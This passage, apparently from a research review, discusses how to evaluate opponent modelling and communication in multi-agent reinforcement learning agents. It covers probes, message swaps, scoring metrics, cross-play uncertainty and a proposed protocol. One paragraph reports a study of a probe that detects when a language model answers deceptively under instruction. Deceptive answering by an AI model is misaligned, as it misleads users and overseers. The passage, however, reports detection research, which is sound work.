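| Speaker consistency, message output untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Speaker consistency, separate networks | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |
| Reward, normal training | 1.43 | 1.63 | 1.12 |
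| Reward, scrambled messages | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Average causal influence | 1.408 | 1.797 | 2.303 |
| Minimum causal influence | 1.386 | 1.792 | 2.303 |
| Games within 2% of the minimum | 89.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |

Under normal training, the agents seemed to announce their moves. In the 2×2 games, the consistency between their messages and their moves was about 0.2, compared with only 0.001 for random messages. In the scrambled version, a random message replaced each real one before the recipient saw it, throughout training. The senders' consistency and all the agents' rewards barely changed. Since no recipient ever saw the real messages, they can't have become informative because they were useful.

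The network's design caused this effect. The action and the message came from separate output layers that shared the layers below. For the agent to choose good actions, the shared layers had to separate situations that call for different actions. A message output connected to these layers therefore tends to produce different messages for different actions, even if its weights are random and never trained. Using a separate network for messages removed most of the effect.

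By the published formula, a message with no effect should have a causal influence score of 0, but the reported minimum is $\ln M$ for $M$ possible messages ($\ln 4 = 1.386$, $\ln 6 = 1.792$ and $\ln 10 = 2.303$). The scores therefore seem to include this constant, and only the excess over it measures influence. In the 2×2 games the average excess was 0.022, about 3% of the 0.69 that a message could add if it fully determined the recipient's choice between two equally likely actions. In the 8×8 games the average excess was zero to three decimal places. So the agents ignored almost all messages, although about a tenth of the 2×2 games showed some influence.

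Lowe and colleagues also explain why the agents could ignore each other's messages without doing much worse. They trained probes to predict the other player's action, and leaving out that player's message hardly lowered the accuracy, because the payoffs already indicated what the other player was likely to do.

### Does this confirm that co-trained agents adapt poorly?

Zhou and colleagues cite the study as confirmation that co-trained agents adapt poorly to changing opponents. They reason that the recipient had learned a best response to one particular sender, so it would do badly if that sender changed its policy, even if the sender announced its intentions.

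The experiments don't test this, because each agent kept the same partner throughout. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) notes that the vast majority of such simulations at the time tested agents with the partners they had trained with. The agents in the main experiments also had no memory of earlier rounds, so they couldn't have adapted during play. In another version, agents remembered five rounds but still kept the same partner. Their consistency scores were lower in the larger games, but again stayed above zero when the messages were scrambled.

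The fact that the recipient ignored the messages is also weak evidence that it fails to adapt, because the messages gave it no new information. It could work out its partner's likely move from the payoffs, and it might do this equally well with any new partner that acts on its own payoffs.

Part of Zhou and colleagues' prediction is still plausible, namely that an agent that ignores messages will miss a warning that its partner is about to do something unusual. A researcher could test this with a sender that picks its moves by tossing a coin and announces them truthfully. The payoffs would no longer predict the sender's move, so the recipient could do well only by using the messages. Comparing its reward with that of a second recipient, trained with such senders from the start, would show how much reward the first one was missing.

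### Memory outside the network

It can be hard to tell whether an agent has memory. Zhou and colleagues describe an agent that stores messages in its own position, which they call state-based bookkeeping. A mover starts at square 0 of a corridor and has to reach one of four targets, on squares 11 to 14. It can move up to five squares per step and loses 1 point for each step. Only a speaker can tell which target is correct, and it sends the mover either A or B at each step. Two letters identify the target: AA means 11, AB means 12, BA means 13 and BB means 14.

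The mover seems to need memory, since it has to combine two letters that arrive at different times. But the following rule uses only its current square and the current letter:

| Current square | On hearing A | On hearing B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Go to 4 | Go to 5 |
| 4 | Go to 7 | Go to 8 |
| 5 | Go to 9 | Go to 10 |
| 7, 8, 9 or 10 | Move four squares (no letter needed) | Move four squares (no letter needed) |

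After one step, the mover's position on square 4 shows that the first letter was A. After two steps, its square identifies the whole message. The mover arrives in three steps, and an agent with a built-in memory could not do better.

An agent could record an opponent's past moves in the same way, through where it stands, what it carries or what it has put down. A "memoryless" comparison agent may therefore have some memory, in which case the comparison understates how much memory is worth. For example, the feedforward cook that Mon-Williams and colleagues compared with their recurrent one could still see its own position and what it was holding. (Repeated rock-paper-scissors has no state to write in, so the result that no memoryless policy can beat 0 on average against uniformly drawn opponents still holds.)

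Zhou and colleagues suggest adding randomness to the environment's transitions. If the mover sometimes slides one square too far, it may land on 5 after hearing A, and will then act as if it had heard B. A researcher can test this more directly by shifting the mover from square 4 to square 5 after the first letter. If it then goes to 13 or 14 instead of 11 or 12, it was using its position as memory.

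Agents can communicate through their actions as well as their messages. Lazaridou and Baroni describe agents that exchanged information through the number of turns they took before ending a game, whatever their messages contained. A researcher who scrambled only the messages would not have detected this exchange.

### What probes can't show

Probe accuracy can be high before the network has learned anything, because it depends on how easily the probed fact can be recovered from the raw input.

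For example, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers to predict the behaviour of two simple automata, each of which takes the other's output as its input. Both automata have hidden states, and the researchers could calculate exactly what an ideal observer would believe about those states. In one version of the experiment, a linear probe recovered these beliefs from the trained network with an $R^2$ of at least 0.998, where 1 is perfect. But a probe on the untrained network already reached at least 0.83, because the sequences were only eight symbols long and even random weights preserved much of the information the probe needed.

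After training, a network may still contain information it doesn't use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads truthfulness from the internal state of the language model Gemma-2-9B as it answers "true" or "false" under instructions to deceive. They broke the internal state down into thousands of features and ranked these by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's answer. The top of the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. The researchers then removed equal numbers of features from different groups. Over five repetitions, removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 10.5% of answers, compared with 5.9% for features that ranked high only on the probe list and 1.0% for random features.

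This experiment didn't involve other agents, but the same caution applies to the partner-speed probes in Overcooked, because Mon-Williams and colleagues read the memory but never altered it.

An agent can also report a fact correctly without using it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model, gpt-oss-20b, find its way through a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three failures they examined, the model chose a direction even though it answered correctly that a wall blocked the way.

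### What removal can't show

One can also remove a message or an opponent model and see whether the agent does worse. Lowe and colleagues warn against doing this only at test time. A network can fail on any unusual input, so a blank message may hurt performance even if the real messages never contained anything useful. Their own definition of positive listening has this weakness because it compares a real message with a blank one. Setting the opponent heatmap to zero, as Petran and Edelkamp do, raises the same problem. Causal influence compares possible messages with one another rather than with a blank one.

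Lowe and colleagues instead recommend training agents from scratch with and without the channel. They regard a higher reward with the channel as sufficient evidence that the agents communicate. Lazaridou and Baroni are more doubtful, because the extra parts of the network may help the agent learn even if no information passes through them. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still measures positive listening by the reward gained when communication is switched on. It also describes an agent, blind by design, that turned towards the prey as soon as a teammate reported finding it. This is good evidence of listening, because the agent couldn't see the prey.

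### Swapping in a realistic alternative

A researcher can replace a message with a real one from another occasion instead of blanking it. The input then looks normal, but its content is wrong. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) uses this test on learning agents, shuffling real messages while keeping the recipient's situation the same. It also requires other checks before a causal claim can be accepted, including one that the agents have no private channel.

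Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, show how much a simple on-off comparison can hide. In their experiments, one language model works on a problem and passes its internal state directly to another, which gives the answer. Let $U$ be the second model's accuracy. The effect of the channel then splits exactly into two parts:

$$U_{\text{right}} - U_{\text{none}} = (U_{\text{wrong}} - U_{\text{none}}) + (U_{\text{right}} - U_{\text{wrong}})$$

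A "right" message is about the current problem, and a "wrong" message is of similar length but about a different problem from the same test. "None" means no message. The table gives the effects in percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems.

| Model and test | Whole effect | Effect of a wrong message | Added by the right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
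| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

In the first row, receiving any message did harm, and the right content made up for most of it, so the channel's overall effect appears close to zero. In the last row, most of the channel's large apparent gain remained when the message was about the wrong problem. This supports Lazaridou and Baroni's doubt about reward gains. Each row covers only 40 to 100 problems, and the effect of the right content in the last row is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

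Zhang and Emu also let the second model write a message to itself with the same amount of computation. In the first row's setting, the content of the other model's message was useful, but no more useful than what the second model wrote alone.

One could run the same tests on an opponent model. For example, a foraging agent could receive a heatmap from a different game. If it did as well as with the right heatmap, the heatmap's benefit wouldn't come from knowing where its current rival was going.

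### Editing what a network believes

When an agent has no separate message or model to swap, researchers have to edit its internal state. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried to steer an agent onto a chosen route by adding directions from a trained probe to its internal state. In one layer, this worked 94.6% of the time. Directions from untrained probes worked 33.7% of the time, so even a fairly high success rate might mean little without a random control.

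A failed edit is also hard to interpret. Okcu and colleagues found that editing the model's internal states gave little control over its action, while reasoning text transplanted from another decision had a strong effect. This could mean that the model doesn't act on the information they edited, or that copies of that information exist elsewhere in the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points to the second possibility. In that study, replacing the internal state of gpt-oss-20b at a single layer never changed its action in 456 attempts, but replacing it at all layers always did.

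Edits can also create states that never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose a network's natural states all lie within a circle of radius $r$, and two of them are $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, at a distance of $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre. This may be harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But it may activate pathways that the network never normally uses, and these can produce the behaviour the researcher was hoping to see.

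Ehrlich and colleagues' experiment deals with many of these problems because they knew the right answer in advance. They replaced the transformer's belief about one automaton with a belief from another sequence and left its belief about the other automaton alone. They then calculated what an ideal observer with this combination of beliefs would predict. With $D$ as the distance between two sets of predictions, the success of an edit is

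$$1 - \frac{D(\text{edited}, \text{target})}{D(\text{unedited}, \text{target})}.$$

A score of 0 means the edit had no effect on the predictions, and 1 means they changed exactly as they should. The average score was about 0.98. Partial edits gave intermediate predictions.

The edits worked only when the researchers chose the right directions in the internal state. The probe's directions sometimes tracked the belief but had little influence on the output. The researchers had to reverse the probe's approach and predict the internal state from the beliefs, which gave directions that barely overlapped with the probe's. The method still did not work well for some kinds of automaton.

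This is strong evidence that a network can keep separate beliefs about two interacting agents and use them to make predictions. But the transformer only observed the agents, without choosing moves or earning rewards, so the experiment doesn't show that a player would act on such beliefs. Xie and colleagues came closer to showing this with GPT-5.4, which made better choices when they gave it its opponent's true beliefs. Their result shows that the model can use a belief it is given, but not that it uses one it has formed itself.

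Mon-Williams and colleagues propose starting an agent with the memory it had at the end of an earlier episode to see whether it adapts faster to the same partner. Giving the agent a memory of a different partner would be a sharper test. Suppose a cook has a memory of a fast server but is now working with a slow one. If it sends the slow server to serve the soup, while an identical cook with an empty memory doesn't, the memory is guiding its decision.

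## How should adaptive methods be compared?

Swapping an agent's memory can show whether the agent uses what it remembers about a partner, but not whether it scores higher than a simpler agent. To find that out, researchers have to run both agents against the same test opponents and compare their scores. The result depends on which opponents they pick, how they calculate the score and how well they tuned each agent.

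### The choice of test opponents

Suppose an agent plays one round of rock-paper-scissors against each of ten opponents, and each opponent always plays one fixed throw. In one pool, six opponents throw rock, three throw paper and one throws scissors. In another, one throws rock, six throw paper and three throw scissors. The table gives total scores.

| Policy | Pool of 6 rock, 3 paper, 1 scissors | Pool of 1 rock, 6 paper, 3 scissors |
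|---|---|---|
| Always rock | −2 | −3 |
| Always paper | +5 | −2 |
| Always scissors | −3 | +5 |

Paper wins by a wide margin in one pool and scissors in the other, although the policies are the same in both. An adaptive agent's score depends less on the mix of opponents. Over 100 rounds against each opponent, the plain tally averages 0.995 points a round in the first pool and 0.988 in the second. But these pools make the tally look stronger than it is, because no opponent changes its throw or learns to predict the agent's.

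The same problem affects tests of opponent modelling. *JaxAHT* (2026) is a software library and benchmark for ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates without agreeing on anything beforehand. It compared algorithms in foraging, Overcooked and Hanabi, with controlled computing budgets and separate tuning for each algorithm. The test teammates included hand-written programs and trained agents. No algorithm was consistently best, and modelling the teammate helped mainly in role-based scenarios.

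A model's average benefit depends on what share of the teammates in the test keep to a role. If a model raised the score by 10 points with these teammates and lowered it by 2 with all others, it would raise the average only if more than one teammate in six kept to a role.

A pool can also contain many opponents that all call for the same reply. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, try to avoid this when choosing test partners. They train candidates with extra rewards tied to particular events in the game, and keep the game's own reward so that the candidates don't sabotage the team. They then train an approximate best response to each candidate and count how often each event occurs when it plays. These counts form a vector $\theta_i$ for candidate $i$. The diversity of a group of partners is

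$$\det(K), \qquad K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j.$$

For two unit vectors, this measure is 0 if the best responses behave identically and 1 if they have no events in common. Two cooks who take different routes to the pot but leave the agent the same job would add no diversity. The measure can miss differences that don't affect the listed events, so its results still depend on which events the designer chooses.

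### What each score rewards

Even with a fixed pool of opponents, the ranking of agents depends on how they are scored. The table compares three agents over 100 rounds against each opponent and gives all figures per round. Regret here is the average gap between the agent's score and the score of the best response to each opponent.

| Agent | Average return, first pool | Average return, second pool | Worst result against any opponent in the pools | Exploitability | Regret, first pool |
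|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0.5 | −0.2 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Uniformly random (average) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain tally | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.005 |

Average return favours agents that do well against common opponents. An agent's worst result against the pool measures its reliability, but only against the opponents the tester included. Exploitability covers every possible opponent, so the random agent ranks first and the tally ties with always throwing paper.

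This kind of regret ranks agents in the same order as average return, because it subtracts every agent's score from the same benchmark. Unlike average return, it shows how much room for improvement remains. An average return of 0.5 might be excellent in a game where no agent could earn more than 0.55, but it is only half of what was available here.

In games where the two players have different roles, testers have to account for the advantage of each role. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, use

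$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1, \pi_2')}{2},$$

where $J$ is player 1's expected return in a two-player zero-sum game, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the agent's policies in the two roles. This is the average return of an opponent that plays a best response and takes each role half the time. In one of their games, a small version of Hex with hidden moves, the player who moves first can always win. An agent tested only as the first player could look unbeatable for that reason alone.

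The ranking of real algorithms also depends on the score used. In Leduc poker, Lanctot and colleagues compared their method, which trains against a mixture of policies, with neural fictitious self-play, a deep-learning version of fictitious play. Neural fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable, but their method earned more against a set of fixed players. Their method's best setting for how evenly to sample training opponents also depended on the score. It was 0.4 for low exploitability and 0.1 for beating the fixed players.

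### The zero of the reward scale

Researchers often express the drop in score caused by a new partner as a proportion of the original score, as Lanctot and colleagues do in their laser-tag experiments. A fall from 30 points to 20 is a loss of 33%. If the designer adds 70 points to every episode's score, the same fall is from 100 to 90, a loss of only 10%. The agents behave identically in both cases, because a bonus that everyone always receives gives no one a reason to play differently.

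Lanctot and colleagues define the basic measure for rewards that are never negative, but both versions of this example meet that condition. The problem gets worse when scores can be negative, because a small drop from a self-play average close to zero can be a very large percentage. Percentages from different games are therefore hard to compare unless zero means something similar in each, such as completing none of the task.

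Partners also differ in how much anyone could earn with them. *JaxAHT* therefore follows Wang and colleagues in dividing the agent's score with each partner by the score of an approximate best response to that partner. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose the best possible score is 40 with a weak partner and 200 with a strong one:

| Agent | With weak partner | With strong partner | Average score | Average share of best possible |
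|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 100 | 68 | 70% |
| B | 20 | 140 | 80 | 60% |

Agent B earns more in total, but agent A comes closer to the best return possible with each partner. The raw average suits a designer who cares about total output, while the normalised average weights weak and strong partners equally.

Dividing by the best response doesn't remove the problem of the zero point. A score that uses two reference policies does:

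$$\frac{J(\pi, o) - J(\pi_0, o)}{J(\mathrm{BR}(o), o) - J(\pi_0, o)}$$

Here $o$ is the opponent, $\mathrm{BR}(o)$ is the best response to it, and $\pi_0$ is a simple policy that the tester chooses in advance, such as moving at random. If the simple policy earns 10, the agent 20 and the best response 30, the agent's score is 50%. Adding 70 to all three leaves the score at 50%. The measure becomes unstable when the simple policy and the best response earn almost the same, but such an opponent is a poor test.

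A best response used to normalise scores also has to be close to optimal. *JaxAHT* reports that training a new agent from scratch with a single teammate often underestimates the best possible score. If the true maximum is 200 and the estimate is 125, an agent that earns 100 appears to reach 80% of the maximum instead of 50%. *JaxAHT* reduces this error by testing every trained best response with every teammate and keeping the highest score for each teammate.

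### Self-play and cross-play averages

If training run $i$ produces policies $\pi_i^1$ and $\pi_i^2$ for the two players, the self-play and cross-play averages over $S$ runs are

$$\overline{SP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} J(\pi_i^1, \pi_i^2), \qquad \overline{XP} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} J(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2).$$

Adding a constant to every score leaves the gap $\overline{SP} - \overline{XP}$ unchanged, but doubling every score doubles the gap.

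Forkel and colleagues show that $\overline{XP}$ is a sound estimate of the average, but that the usual calculation of its uncertainty is wrong because it treats every pairing as independent evidence. Eight runs form 28 possible pairs, but each run appears in seven of them, so one unusually poor run lowers seven scores.

Suppose the score of a pair is a constant plus an independent contribution from each of its two runs. Treating the 28 pairs as independent then makes the standard error three times too small. Forkel and colleagues instead use each run in only one pair, which leaves four independent scores. Under this assumption, nothing is lost, because the four pairs include every run once and have the same average as all 28. If some runs are compatible only with certain others, the full set of pairs does contain extra information, but the standard error still has to account for the shared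 runs.

This remedy is hard to apply when a researcher can do only a few runs. Forkel and colleagues themselves used the usual formula for their main Hanabi results, partly because a single two-player run took more than 40 hours.

Test partners are another source of uncertainty. Simmons and colleagues, who tested agents in the shared Lunar Lander game, averaged the 40 episodes that each agent played with each partner. They then estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly sampling both agents and partners at random, with replacement. Each sample used the same partners for every agent. Drawing partners separately for each of the ten agents would have understated the uncertainty due to partners by a factor of about 3.

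The choice of partners mattered most among those with human-like limitations, whose scores had a standard deviation of over 100 points. Randomly drawing 15 such partners adds a standard error of at least 26 points, compared with about 2 to 8 points for the other kinds. Playing more episodes with the same 15 partners wouldn't reduce this error.

### Scores with several peaks

An average can be particularly misleading when training leads to a few distinct outcomes. Suppose each run settles on one of two incompatible conventions with equal probability. Four runs will all settle on the same convention 12.5% of the time, and cross-play will then show no loss. With eight runs, the chance is under 1%.

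Wolski and colleagues found several peaks in the cross-play scores of agents trained by Other-Play in the card game Yokai. In one version of the algorithm, three of the eight runs were clearly weaker than the rest. Those three runs appear in 18 of the 28 possible pairs, so they affect almost two thirds of the scores. Using each run in only one pair doesn't lower this share on average, but it shows the uncertainty more accurately. A plot of the individual scores would also show that few pairs score near the average.

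### Different code for the same method

Agents trained from different seeds normally share all their code, but an agent's real partners may have been built by another team. In August 2026, Wolski and colleagues tested whether this matters for Other-Play. They built 22 implementations, which used three kinds of network and differed in details such as the learning-rate schedule, starting weights, number of layers and discount factor. They trained each with eight seeds, producing 176 policies. They then discarded the 11 implementations whose average self-play score was below 5, leaving 88 policies, all with recurrent networks.

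| Partners come from | Mean score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The same implementation, different seeds | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Different implementations | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

The difference is only 0.04 points, with a 95% interval of about −0.25 to 0.33 by a rough calculation that treats the two means as independent. The experiment could therefore have missed a loss of up to about 7%, but it rules out a collapse like the one seen between separate seeds in Hanabi under ordinary self-play. So for Other-Play in Yokai, testing with different seeds is a reasonable substitute for testing with different code.

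Wolski and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one game, one base algorithm and one coordination method. Discarding weak implementations is reasonable, since a team can check its agent's self-play score before releasing it, but the result applies only to implementations that pass this check. The same researchers also wrote all the variants, whereas independent teams might interpret the description of Other-Play differently, for example by disagreeing about which features of a game are interchangeable. A difference in how the input image was centred may explain why two groups reported such different scores for Other-Play in OvercookedV2.

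The study also assumes that all the teams chose Other-Play. It provides no evidence about partners trained by other methods, or about people.

### Unequal tuning

A new method can look better because its designers spent more time tuning it. Rudolph and colleagues tested this possibility in five two-player games with hidden information. They compared three general policy-gradient methods, including PPO, with four methods designed for such games, including the one that Lanctot and colleagues introduced. For each method, they tried 50 combinations of settings, with three seeds per combination in each game. They then retrained the best five combinations with ten new seeds, bringing the total to 7,000 training runs.

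None of the specialised methods outperformed the general ones, and most did considerably worse. Rudolph and colleagues suggest several reasons why PPO had looked weak in earlier studies. Researchers expected it to fail, so they may have stopped tuning it too early. It also seems to need a larger entropy bonus in these games than in single-agent tasks. Many studies also judged agents by matches against one another, and those results can be cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

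The specialised methods might have done better with longer training or settings outside the search range. Four of the five games were also fairly similar. The experiment measured exploitability and head-to-head results, so it doesn't show which method adapts best to a weak or changing opponent.

The final stage uses new seeds because the best of many noisy results is usually partly lucky. If 50 combinations of settings are equally good, and each measured average has a standard error of 1 point, the highest will overstate its true value by about 2.2 points on average. The highest of five will overstate it by about 1.2. A method tuned over 50 combinations would therefore seem to beat an equally good method tuned over five by about 1 point. Retraining the chosen settings with new seeds removes this advantage.

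Tuning can greatly affect a comparison between methods. In Hanabi, the best earlier method designed for coordination scored 24.30 in cross-play, almost 9 points more than standard PPO with a low entropy bonus. But when Forkel and colleagues raised the bonus, standard PPO scored slightly higher than the specialised method, and they confirmed this score with new seeds. In Overcooked, the earlier studies they cite set the bonus no higher than 0.1, although cross-play in some kitchens kept improving up to 0.5.

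### Unequal memory, data and information

If an agent has both an opponent model and a memory, and the baseline has neither, the comparison can't show whether the model or the memory helped. Mridul and colleagues' PPO baseline and Petran and Edelkamp's Q-network baseline both lacked memory. A fair baseline has a recurrent network of similar size and trains against the same opponents for as many steps as the other agent, including any steps used to train the opponent model beforehand.

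Simmons and colleagues gave their population-trained agents equally large pools of training partners, but they couldn't match what the partners saw. Only the partner in the co-learning condition saw its teammate's actions, so the co-learning agent may have come to rely on a partner that reacts faster than a person could.

Comparisons should also account for the information each method has about opponents. LIAM uses its opponents' private observations during training, which is a legitimate advantage if a designer really will have such data. But to credit the gain to the opponent model itself, a researcher would have to let the baseline use the same data in some other way, for instance through a critic used only in training.

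Researchers sometimes leave a method out to keep the comparison fair. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), a study of agents that steer their human teammates, omits TALENTS, a recent method, because it uses hand-designed high-level actions. The remaining methods all choose from the same basic moves in Overcooked, which makes it easier to see what the new training objective contributes. But TALENTS had outperformed two of the other baselines, so a reader can't tell whether the new method is the best available. Reporting TALENTS separately, with a note about its extra knowledge of the task, would have shown both what the objective contributes and how the new method compares with TALENTS.

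The study also samples training partners uniformly, although some methods normally train more with difficult partners. That extra training shifts the goal from maximising average performance towards maximising worst-case performance. An agent trained for one goal is at a disadvantage when scored on the other, even if its method is good.

### Opponents from the training procedure

Test partners that an agent has never met can still resemble its training partners. If the same procedure generates both, they are likely to share habits, which gives an agent trained on that procedure an advantage over its competitors. Wang and colleagues note that cross-play between different methods has a similar flaw, because some of the test partners may closely resemble those one of the agents trained with. Removing these partners from only that agent's test would create a new problem, since the agents would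 then face different pools. Simmons and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing two agents only on kinds of partner that neither had trained with.

Hand-written opponents provide another check. *ConventionPlay* (2026), which trains agents to work with partners of limited ability, uses three test populations built separately from any training population. The first covers the known conventions of each task, the second contains partners that can follow only some of those conventions, and the third consists of hand-written programs. These programs include a stubborn version of tit-for-tat that copies its partner's action only if it can perform that action.

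*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes four families of hand-written teammates that differ in how much of the task they can complete alone. It also uses trained teammates, chosen for each kitchen layout by discarding candidates that score 20 or less and picking 20 of the rest at random. This stops hopeless partners from dominating the results, but it also removes the beginners that an agent working with people might meet. A separate score for weak partners would show how well the agent works with them.

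### A protocol

To find out what an opponent model adds, a researcher can train eight versions of one agent, covering every combination of three choices:

| Choice | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Sees only the current observation | Has a recurrent state |
| Varied training | Learns together with one opponent | Trains against a pool of different opponents |
| Explicit model | Has extra layers trained only for reward | Has the same layers, trained to predict the opponent's next action |

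The extra layers keep all versions the same size within each memory condition. The model should receive the same inputs as the policy, because otherwise it could give a supposedly memoryless agent access to the past.

A researcher could use two small games, the matching game for partners and matching pennies for rivals, with players choosing left or right for 100 rounds in each. Opponents with fixed habits behave the same way in both games, so any effect of sharing rewards must come from opponents that learn. The researcher can then repeat the experiment in a larger game, such as Overcooked or foraging.

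| Test | What the opponent does | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar opponent | Follows a policy from training | Average return |
| Replacement | Is new at the start of the episode, and comes from one of several sources, including hand-written programs | Return in each round, and the gap from the best response |
| Switch | Changes policy at a random round without warning, or in some episodes never changes | Points lost after the switch, and points lost to false alarms when there is none |
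| Ordinary learner | Updates its policy to increase its own reward | Total return from first episode to last |
| Exploiter (rival game only) | Trains against a frozen copy of the agent | Lowest average return |

Regret can be misleading when opponents react to the agent, as in the example of defecting against tit-for-tat. For the tests with learners, a better benchmark is the total return of an agent trained specifically with each learner.

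The researcher should try the same number of settings for each version, say 20 with three seeds each, and choose among them using a separate group of opponents. The researcher then trains ten new copies of each version with its best settings and tests every copy against the same set of test opponents. This takes 480 runs for tuning and 80 for the final test in each game. That amount of computation is manageable for simple games. *JaxAHT* reports training 300 copies of LIAM in a small foraging game in about two hours on a single graphics processor.

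The most important result is the difference the model makes to an agent that already has the other two advantages:

$$\Delta = J(\text{memory, varied training, model}) - J(\text{memory, varied training, no model})$$

The researcher should calculate $\Delta$ separately for each test and decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. If $\Delta$ is close to zero and its confidence interval excludes any difference of that size, the agent didn't need the model in that test. A wide interval around zero would be inconclusive. If $\Delta$ is clearly positive, replacing the model's predictions with those from an episode with a different opponent can help show whether the agent uses the predictions to choose its moves or only benefited from the model during training.
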